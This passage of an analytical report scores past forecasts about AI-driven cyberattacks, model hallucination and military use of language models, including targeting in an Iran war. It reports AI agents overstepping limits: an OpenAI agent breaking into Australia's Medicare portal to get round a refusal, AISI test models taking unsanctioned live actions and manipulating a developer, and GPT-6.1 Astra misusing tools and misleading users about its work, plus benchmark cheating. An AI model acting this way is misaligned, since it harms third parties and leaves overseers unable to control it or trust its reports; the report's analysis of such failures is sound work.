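| An unattended breach of a real target, by anyone's agents | Hugging Face, July 2026, if not one of Anthropic's cases | Failed, score 0.49 | Failed, score 0.49 |
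| Use by a hostile attacker, with no person involved | None publicly known | Held if no case emerges in time, score 0.09 | Open, score 0.09 or 0.49 |

The deadline matters only if the forecast is read as being about use by a hostile attacker. That reading is the closest to the document's purpose, and under it the forecast is still unresolved.

In its second sentence, however, the NCSC said that skilled people "will need to" stay in the loop. One successful attack without them is enough to refute that, whoever owned the agents, and the Hugging Face breach did so within 14 months. A company that took the assessment to mean that a human would be behind any serious attack would have been wrong by July 2026.

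Access to the models may largely determine whether hostile attackers follow before the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. CyberScoop reported in June that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) still expected such abilities to become broadly available within the year.

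The NCSC sensibly chose "unlikely" over "highly unlikely" or "remote chance", so its penalty is a moderate 0.49 even if the forecast fails.

### What the NCSC got right

The NCSC warned that technical surprise was likely but did not define the term. The results of April and May 2026 are a good candidate, because two models in a row substantially exceeded a trend that AISI had revised upwards only that February.

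The two judgements also fit together better than they first appear to. Take "likely" as 65% and "unlikely" as 30%. If full automation could come about only through a technical surprise, the chance of automation given a surprise was

0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

A reader who did this sum would have known to reconsider the forecast about automation as soon as a surprise occurred.

The NCSC's analysts also judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would come from AI that helps to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Mythos Preview confirmed this within a year. This forecast was more informative than the "almost certain" ones because the analysts could have picked phishing or malware, which had both received more attention.

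The time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks that use it had already fallen to days, and they expected AI to shorten it further. Attackers can learn from a security update where the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. Two of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test a very similar task, in which a model is given the description of a known flaw and has to write a working exploit. Mythos Preview's improvements on these two benchmarks were among its largest. Security agencies have since said that the interval is shrinking, though one of them, the NCSC, is in effect judging its own forecast.

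It is possible to put four of the NCSC's more informative judgements together, using the midpoints of its probability terms.

| Judgement | Stated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced uses before 2025 (2024) | 30% | 0.09 |
| Technical surprise (2025) | 65% | 0.12 |
| Vulnerability research the most significant development (2025) | 85% | 0.02 |
| Fully automated advanced attacks (2025) | 30% | 0.09 or 0.49 |

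The average score is 0.08 if no attack before the deadline counts as fully automated, and 0.18 if one does. Both are better than the 0.25 from giving every prediction a 50% chance. The NCSC did not do badly on any reading, though four judgements are too few to prove skill, and it is somewhat generous to say that a "surprise" took place.

The NCSC's remaining prediction was that critical systems might become more vulnerable by 2027 if defenses lagged. Defenses probably did lag, since Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complained in November 2026 that far too many organizations had been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. It is harder to establish whether critical systems became more vulnerable. Horne said in June that his teams had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May, and that states were probably behind about three-quarters of them,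 according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). These figures don't show how many incidents involved AI, or whether the attacks would have failed a few years earlier.

### How the NCSC's position changed in 2026

On April 22, 2026, two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Horne reportedly told Sky News that he did not consider AI a national security threat "at present". That wording is the reporter's paraphrase in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026), but the article directly quotes his reason, that new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities".

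The rest of the interview was less complacent than this remark sounds on its own. Horne called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and said that the time available to install critical updates was falling from days to minutes. The government had sent business leaders an open letter about the danger six days before the interview.

His reason was accurate. Epoch AI noted that even Mozilla, which was impressed by Mythos Preview, had not seen it discover an entirely new class of vulnerability. But his conclusion may not follow. If many essential services run on outdated software, a tool that quickly exposes known kinds of weakness in that software could still threaten national security.

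By the summer, Horne was saying much the same. On June 17, he disclosed a new assessment that attackers would be "highly likely" to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in critical infrastructure's aging technology. Five days later, he and the heads of the other Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies signed a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). It predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement cites no classified evidence for this. It also doesn't define what would count as a transformation, so the prediction would be hard to prove wrong.

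The NCSC's annual review followed on November 3, 2026. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, reported that the agency now considered it highly likely that ransomware using AI-powered malware would hit critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Horne also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

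Horne's message changed during the year mostly in its urgency. In both April and November, he explained that AI let people exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a far greater scale but had not created new ways to attack. In his reported statements, he doesn't revisit the 2025 judgement about full automation. That is a pity, because the Hugging Face breach is direct evidence on it, and the agency that made the forecast is best placed to say whether the breach counts.

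The ransomware forecast is easier to score than the 2025 forecast because it specifies a type of event, a type of target and a probability of 80 to 90%. It will score about 0.02 if such an attack happens by the deadline and about 0.72 if none does. The deadline is again ambiguous, since "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. Investigators also may not be able to tell whether AI wrote or ran a given piece of malware.

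### Verdicts

Joyce made the claims from April 2023, and Hamin and Scott made those from February 2024. The rest are from the NCSC or its chief executive.

| Date | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI won't automate all attacks within a year | Held | Models could barely do beginners' tasks in April 2024 |
| April 2023 | AI can't find all the zero-days in a piece of software | Held | Nobody can show that a search has found them all |
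| April 2023 | AI won't replace hackers in the near term | Not scoreable | No date |
| April 2023 | Hackers who use AI will do better than those who don't | Held | GTG-1002 worked faster than people could, though no controlled comparison exists |
| April 2023 | Examples of weaponized AI within the year would be no surprise | Held | Every type of attacker was using AI by January 2024 |
| February 2024 | Language models don't beat existing tools at finding vulnerabilities | Held, then overtaken | Big Sleep, November 2024 |
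| February 2024 | No evidence that they can complete several phases of an attack unaided | Held, then overtaken | Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in April 2026 |
| January 2024 | Advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Held | No public case |
| January 2024 | AI will give skilled attackers minimal help with lateral movement | Not scoreable | No measure of help, though GTG-1002 suggests the estimate was too low |
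| May 2025 | Attackers are unlikely to have fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 | Open | No known case, and the period probably runs through 2027 |
| May 2025 | Skilled people will need to remain in the loop | Failed | The Hugging Face breach, July 2026 |
| May 2025 | Finding and exploiting flaws will be the most significant development | Held | Mythos Preview |
| May 2025 | Technical surprise is likely | Held | Two models far above AISI's trend |
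| May 2025 | Critical systems may become more vulnerable if defenses lag | Open | Incident counts don't isolate the effect of AI |
| April 2026 | AI is not a national security threat at present | Not scoreable | No threshold, and the wording is a reporter's |
| November 2026 | Ransomware with AI-powered malware will hit critical infrastructure by 2028 | Open | The date has not come |

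## The claim that models would stay unreliable

At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, Craig Martell said that a soldier asking a chatbot how to set up new technology would need "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, according to VentureBeat. He said a made-up answer about which part connects to which could cause an explosion. The GTG-1002 hackers, by contrast, could tolerate Claude's made-up login details.

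### What Martell and Kannegieter claimed

Martell worried as much about how people read a model's output as about the model itself. He told the DEF CON audience that people evolved to treat anything that speaks fluently as a reasoning being. He asked how long it would take to find the false statements in 30 paragraphs of generated text. People often ask a model about subjects they don't know, where they most need help and take the longest to find errors. In May, Breaking Defense had quoted his fear that the military would trust ChatGPT too much before it had any way to validate the answers.

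He wanted what he called acceptability conditions, a tested standard of accuracy for each use. According to The Decoder, he wanted something similar to the standards for self-driving cars, along with tools that check a model's output automatically. He used his own car as an example in the interview that SecurityWeek ran as *Insider Q&A*. He used its adaptive cruise control but not its lane-keeping, which he didn't trust.

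First drafts met his conditions easily, because a person would edit them. In Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force* (2023), he ruled out "anything kinetic", meaning lethal force.

Martell did not firmly predict that the errors would last. He told Congress in March 2024 that hallucination "hasn't gone away yet" and that, according to some research, it never would, Washington Technology reported in *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024). He was "very uncomfortable" with any output that was hard to validate. A month earlier, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who ran the Pentagon's generative AI task force, had said it was unclear whether the problem could be fixed, as Dou, Tiku and De Vynck (2024) reported in The Washington Post.

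Kannegieter was more definite that August, writing that hallucination "lacks a solution" and citing Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who had called it an inherent feature of language models. Kannegieter argued that internet access would not help, because a model still could not tell which information was right. He also saw no reason to think training on human feedback would remove the errors that made models "unusable in safety-critical contexts".

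The claim that models would stay unreliable combines two predictions, that errors will persist and that they will prevent serious use. The second doesn't follow from the first, since people make errors too and organizations have ways of catching them.

### Why models make things up

The most influential explanation of hallucination comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at OpenAI. The paper compares producing true statements with the simpler problem of sorting statements into true and false. A model that can't sort statements reliably will also produce false ones.

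When facts follow no pattern, it is very hard for a model to tell true statements about them from false ones. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from her name. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

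Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers mostly judge models by tests that discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model that has a probability p of being right expects p points from a guess and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, the expected score for a guess is

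p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of nine, only above 90%. To make a model hold back until it was as sure as Martell's soldier needed, the penalty would have to be 99,999 points.

Training on human feedback adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a model can earn a higher rating by sounding sure. Even WildBench, a test of real user conversations that gives some credit for expressing uncertainty, may score "I don't know" below an answer with minor hallucinations.

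*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. If the proof is right, Kannegieter was correct that no complete solution exists. But the proof doesn't establish how often a model must be wrong, and a low enough error rate would be acceptable for most purposes.

The same review also cites evidence against his explanation. Kannegieter wrote that models lacking an internal picture of the world can't tell when their outputs make sense. Research by Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models could estimate fairly well how likely they were to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Such models have some of the information they need to abstain, and better scoring could train them to use it.

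### How far error rates fell

The main tests ask short factual questions and don't let the model look anything up. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 of these questions, each with one right answer. OpenAI chose questions that its earlier models tended to get wrong, so error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for GPT-4o. These figures match OpenAI's SimpleQA results.

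PersonQA, another OpenAI test, asks about public figures. In OpenAI's results, the reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. It also got more questions right, 59% compared with 47%, because it attempted more of them.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed its AA-Omniscience test to discourage guessing by deducting a point for each wrong answer. The test has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it fails to get right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% but answered more than half of all the questions correctly, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right.

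| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Later model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o, nearly 60% | GPT-4.5, about 37% | February 2025 |
| PersonQA | o1, 16% | o3, 33% | April 2025 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini, 75% | GPT-5-thinking-mini, 26% | August 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% | February 2026 |

The rate fell by about two-fifths to two-thirds in three of the four comparisons. Each row compares two models on one test, so the rows don't form a single trend.

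The third row, which OpenAI published alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, shows most clearly what they meant. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right, slightly fewer than o4-mini's 24%, but it declined to answer 52% of them, while o4-mini declined only 1%. As a result, o4-mini made almost three times as many errors, yet it would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer false statements because it abstained more often, not because it had learned more facts.

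Martell hypothesized in 2023 that training on more data would make hallucinations more likely. GPT-4.5's result also counts against this hypothesis, because GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and hallucinated less. This evidence is only suggestive, since OpenAI doesn't publish how much data it used.

Models make fewer errors when they can search the web. OpenAI reported that with search, GPT-5's responses to typical ChatGPT requests were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. This figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, and *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that performance remained uneven across tasks.

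None of these results comes near Martell's standard of five nines, and none of the tests could have shown that a model met it. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 questions, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. Showing an error rate below 0.001% takes about 300,000 questions without an error, and all of them have to resemble what soldiers will ask. Martell told Congress that measuring the value of models over time would be the biggest task for his successor, Radha Plumb.

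### Why fewer errors can mean less checking

Horowitz and Kahn had studied over-trust in AI before they criticized the rush to AGI. In an experiment published in 2024, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The study suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a user less careful, though it wasn't about chatbots.

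Fluent text makes the problem worse because a false answer reads just like a true one, as the beginners in Hamin and Scott's hacking experiment found. The failure Kendall cited, a lawyer's use of invented cases, happened even though the lawyer could have looked the cases up in minutes.

Harm may fall by less than the error rate does. Someone who finds a mistake in every second answer soon learns to check all of them, but if only one answer in 200 is wrong, the same person may read for weeks without finding a mistake and stop checking. This is an inference from how people behave with other automated systems, and it is why Martell wanted checks that don't depend on a person staying alert.

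### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In all of Martell's examples, a person acted on a false answer. By 2026, agents could act on their own, and several had done things nobody had asked for or allowed. His 2023 *Statement of Dr. Craig Martell* to a House committee promised ways for troops to report "unpredicted behavior" and disengage a system. But neither he nor Kannegieter described an agent that interprets its task correctly and breaks into someone else's computer to complete it.

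On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was internally testing a model without the usual safeguards of its public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents presented to parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent then found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

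The agent worked around the portal's refusal to give it certain information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that it chose to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The delay in detecting the breach was arguably more serious than the damage. OpenAI had identified the breach by August 12, in a review of billions of past runs, and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. It sent the notice to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see it until the next day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between identifying the breach and notifying the agency to "validating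 and investigating the facts".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

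The second case happened at AISI, an institute that tests AI for such dangers. From July 25 to 28, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AISI ran cyber challenges with seven models. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a software developer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

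AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI concluded that the attempts had failed and had caused no known real-world harm. The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but that isn't a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had given the models hacking tasks and switched off their developers' filters for blocking dangerous requests.

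The third case was GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had intended to sell. In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled its October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users (The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and persist when it met obstacles, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Origo also reported that in testing, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more inclined than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done.

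These failures probably have something in common with hallucination. Training that rewards right answers regardless of the model's confidence encourages guessing. Similarly, agents could learn to get around obstacles if training rewards finished tasks regardless of how they were finished. None of the three investigations established this as the cause, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests fits the same pattern.

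A more capable model may hallucinate less because it knows more and has less need to guess, but this kind of failure may become more dangerous because a more persistent and skillful agent can get past more barriers. More capable models don't necessarily break more rules, though. Developers can evidently improve this behavior, but they can also lose the improvement in the next version. According to Origo, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.1 then did worse on some of the measures.

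It is also hard to know how common such incidents are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collected 21 incidents from recent Anthropic safety reports, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Most of the list comes from Anthropic's disclosures, so it mainly reflects which companies report incidents.

### When a fallible tool is still useful

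The usual reply to Martell and Kannegieter is that a tool can make mistakes and still be useful if checking its work is cheap. A short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a task takes a person time T, checking the model's answer takes time c, and the answer is right with probability p. If the check catches every mistake and the person then does the task by hand, the average time spent is

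c + (1 − p)T

If a person checks a model's work and redoes the job when the model is wrong, using the model saves time on average whenever checking takes less time than the job's length multiplied by the probability that the model is right. If a programming job takes four hours and running the tests takes ten minutes, the model saves time on average if it is right more than about 4% of the time. If checking a four-hour report also takes four hours, the model saves no time even if it is right 99% of the time.

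Coding is the best case for using an unreliable model, because compilers and tests do much of the checking and a programmer can usually undo a bad change. That helps explain how Anthropic could merge code written mostly by Claude while Claude still made mistakes. But tests protect much less against an agent that cheats on them.

Summaries are harder to check. Lugo wanted reliable ones to help officers manage the flow of information. A reader can catch a false sentence in a summary by checking the document it cites, but can find omissions only by reading everything the model read, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

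Intelligence judgments may be impossible to check in time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked a team at Carnegie Mellon University to study how intelligence agencies might use language models. The team asked models to describe what happened with the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. Dou and colleagues quote one response that kept repeating that the Chinese would get it right next time. An analyst would quickly reject that answer, but a well-written, wrong judgment about why China sent the balloon is far more dangerous because the analyst can't look up the right answer, which may stay secret for years.

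In targeting, checking a model's output is slow and mistakes can't be undone. A model that is right about 99% of 1,000 proposed targets is wrong about ten, and its output doesn't show which ten. A person can check each target against independent evidence, but commanders who adopted the model for speed will be tempted to shorten the check. The check is also much weaker than it looks if the person sees only the evidence the model selected.

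The agent incidents also weaken the reply because people who supervise an agent often rely on its own account of what it did, since reading the full record would take too long. GPT-6.1 Astra's account of its work was one of the two things that fell short of OpenAI's standard. A supervisor needs logs that the agent can't alter, and someone or something has to read them. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach in its own records.

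Martell had already allowed for much of this, because his rule depended on how easily someone could check the output and how much harm an error could do. The Pentagon adopted a similar position. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the CDAO, the office he had led, stated that the technology would never be perfect and that leaders should use it only where it was well suited. It also recommended continuing rapid pilot projects with generative AI and noted that companies were already starting to reduce hallucinations. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) concluded that models are better suited to supporting roles than to leading strategic decisions.

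### Verdicts

Martell's record is better than Kannegieter's here, mainly because he judged each use separately. Whether armed forces use language models in planning or targeting doesn't settle Kannegieter's claim about safety-critical work, because an organization can use a tool that isn't reliable enough to be safe.

| Date | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | People believe fluent answers even when they are wrong | Held | Invented legal cases reached a court, and experiments found over-reliance on AI advice |
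| 2023–2024 | Errors will persist | Held | Rates fell on most tests but remained far above zero, and agents developed new kinds of failure |
| August 2024 | Models can't tell when their outputs make sense | Failed | Larger models could already estimate their own accuracy on some kinds of question |
| August 2024 | Errors will prevent serious use | Failed | Companies rely on error-prone agents for code, where checking is cheap |
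| August 2024 | Errors make models unusable in safety-critical work | Not scoreable | No error rate marks the limit, and use alone doesn't prove a tool safe |

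## The claim that language models had little military use

The best-known form of this claim is Frank Kendall's June 2023 remark that generative AI had "limited utility" for the military "so far". He also said the Air Force had some way to go before it could rely on such tools for operational orders, the documents that tell each unit what to do and when. According to Breaking Defense, he gave no date for this forecast and expected the tools to help with some tasks.

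In the same interview, Kendall praised another kind of AI, saying neural networks could be "very helpful" with pattern recognition, targeting and sorting intelligence. The US military has since built language models into the system it uses for those jobs, though many reports credit those models with work that older software does.

### Why command might resist automation

Kendall was judging a product that might improve. Two scholars at the University of Leicester made a much bolder claim. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argued that predictions of AI making command decisions, or even assisting with them, are "dangerously wrong". They submitted the article in early November 2022, four weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published it the following August. Their central argument has four steps:

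1. Machine learning works by induction, which means generalizing from past examples.
2. Command in war requires abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete clues to the best explanation. A commander who finds a bridge intact has to guess whether the enemy forgot it, needs it or has mined it.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can substitute for the other.
4. More data and computing power therefore can't make AI fit to command, in a single battle or a whole war.

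Hunter and Bowen also drew on the computer science concept of undecidable problems, which no procedure can solve in every case. They cited a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to act as a general-purpose computer, so no program can work out the winner from every possible position. By their reasoning, war should be even less calculable because it has no printed rules. But people can't solve every case of an undecidable problem either. Good Magic players win without solving the game, and a commander only has to do better than the enemy.

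Hunter and Bowen's argument about logic looked stronger in 2023 than it does now. Working out the goal of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game is a form of abduction, and GPT-6 Astra did it well. Hunter and Bowen could fairly reply that those games have fixed rules and no enemy trying to deceive the player, but they would then be conceding that war differs from a game in more than the logic it requires.

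A better argument today would be that reasoning models learn from checkable answers, and nobody can rerun a campaign to check whether a different order would have saved it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) emphasizes the institutions around the software. On that view, an armed force should find it easier to automate supply, where it has agreed procedures and decent records, than to automate a battle.

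### Paperwork and planning

The Pentagon now uses language models for the kind of document work that Kendall thought ChatGPT too unreliable to do. Cameron Stanley, who holds Craig Martell's old post as chief digital and AI officer, described some of this work under oath in June 2026. His written statement was about a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026), a report for The Hill, quotes his list of the tasks it supports, which include planning, writing reports, forecasting supply needs, managing personnel and "red-teaming" (thinking through a problem as the enemy would). This official statement describes the software's uses but doesn't measure how well it works.

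In a smaller example from the US Army War College, the introduction to Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that replacing military judgment with faster computation will not bring an advantage in decision-making. According to a note under the introduction, AI helped create the text.

Military planners have also tested language models on a harder job, drafting the alternative plans, called courses of action, that a staff presents to its commander. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system for this. COA-GPT's developers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested it in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, where it produced plans within seconds. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, credits AI with speeding up operations, giving commanders more options and reducing their staffs' workload. But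 success in a video game that keeps score is only weak evidence that the plans would be good in a war.

Speed may also be the wrong goal. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, wrote that the willingness to say no is now scarcer in headquarters than time. Even if a model can produce ten plausible plans in a minute, someone still has to reject nine of them, which takes as much judgment as before. The article appeared on February 26, 2026, two days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

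### Maven and the chatbots inside it

Most of the evidence from that war concerns the Maven Smart System, which is older than the chatbots it now contains. Google built the original tools for Project Maven to help analysts search huge amounts of video, then withdrew in 2018 after employees objected. Palantir took over and turned Maven into a platform for command, intelligence and targeting. It uses specialized models to detect objects in images and combines data from many other sources. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists Maven's three core functions as proposing targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage.

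The same article sets out how the US military plans strikes, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, and a list of places not to strike.
3. A specialist matches targets with available weapons.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
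6. Operations staff use the plan to write air tasking orders for the units.

Maven speeds up at least some of these steps. Kendall's "operational orders" come last, and none of the main public accounts of the Iran war reports that a language model wrote them.

Defense One calls Anthropic's Claude an add-on to Maven, which could combine data and assess damage before language models existed. According to Joshi, Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate the other modules. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) likewise calls it a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting. Maven's other tools predate Claude, so the system can run without it, but that is weak evidence of how much work Claude did after Palantir connected it.

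Claude has a larger role in leaked accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). The Washington Post's sources said that before the attack, Maven with Claude had produced hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance (recounted in News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). The Post's sources were describing the two systems together, so their account can be true even if Claude never picked a target. The Journal's phrase "target identification" is harder to reconcile with Joshi's account, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

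### Which model helped in Iran

Hours before the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over the company's terms. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Central Command used Claude despite the order. Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026) reported on March 4 that Central Command was still using it.

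In June, Stanley credited Grok in a sworn statement. He linked "the Grok Gov Model" to strikes on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours and confirmed that Project Maven uses Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. If he meant the first four days of the war, he was describing a period when the press had found that Maven was using Claude. Perhaps Maven was running both. Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since the government filed his statement to defend the gas turbines that power an xAI data center against an environmental lawsuit.

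The Hill reported that the chatbot enabled the 2,000 strikes. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, in which the strikes were enabled by "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows", which could include much software besides Grok. Stanley's statement is good evidence that the military uses language models in targeting, but not of how much any one of them contributed.

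Officially, humans made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, RTÉ reported. Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target.

| Task | System | What it did | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, supply, personnel | Grok | Supports drafting, forecasting and analysis | Not stated | Official, in a lawsuit |
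| Intelligence and battle simulation, Iran | Claude | Helped assess intelligence and simulate battles | Not stated | Leaked |
| Listing and ranking targets, Iran | Maven with Claude | Suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates | People, officially | Leaked |
| Coordinating Maven's tools, Iran | Claude | Linked other modules and models | People, officially | Partly inferred |
| Matching weapons to targets, Iran | Maven | Helped staff choose weapons | People, officially | Official |
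| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | Claude | Helped with planning, in an unspecified way | Not stated | Leaked |

The fifth row counts as official because senior officials described that use of Maven, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). None of those officials appears to have said that a language model did the matching.

America's opponents also used language models. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The attempt doesn't prove that Claude helped, but people on both sides of the war evidently thought it was worth using.

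### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials involved in it spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

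The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and painted walls and play markings a year later. One analyst noted changes to the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

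The officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Martell had feared this kind of over-trust, but Bloomberg's account doesn't show that a language model made the error or even handled the file. Palantir denied that its software was at fault and said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also removed some of the other checks when he cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the school. If such a review takes 20 minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about 33 hours each, while one person would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Faster software widened the gap between proposing targets and checking them, but the staff cuts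 alone would have made a full review impossible in the time available.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If that is true, AI can make targeting more accurate as well as faster, but someone has to ask for it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely do. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also quotes his warning that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by false assumptions.

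### Wargames with language models

Experiments on military judgment mostly test whether a model escalates a crisis. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. Each country's options ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated unpredictably, sometimes when the scenario began peacefully. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

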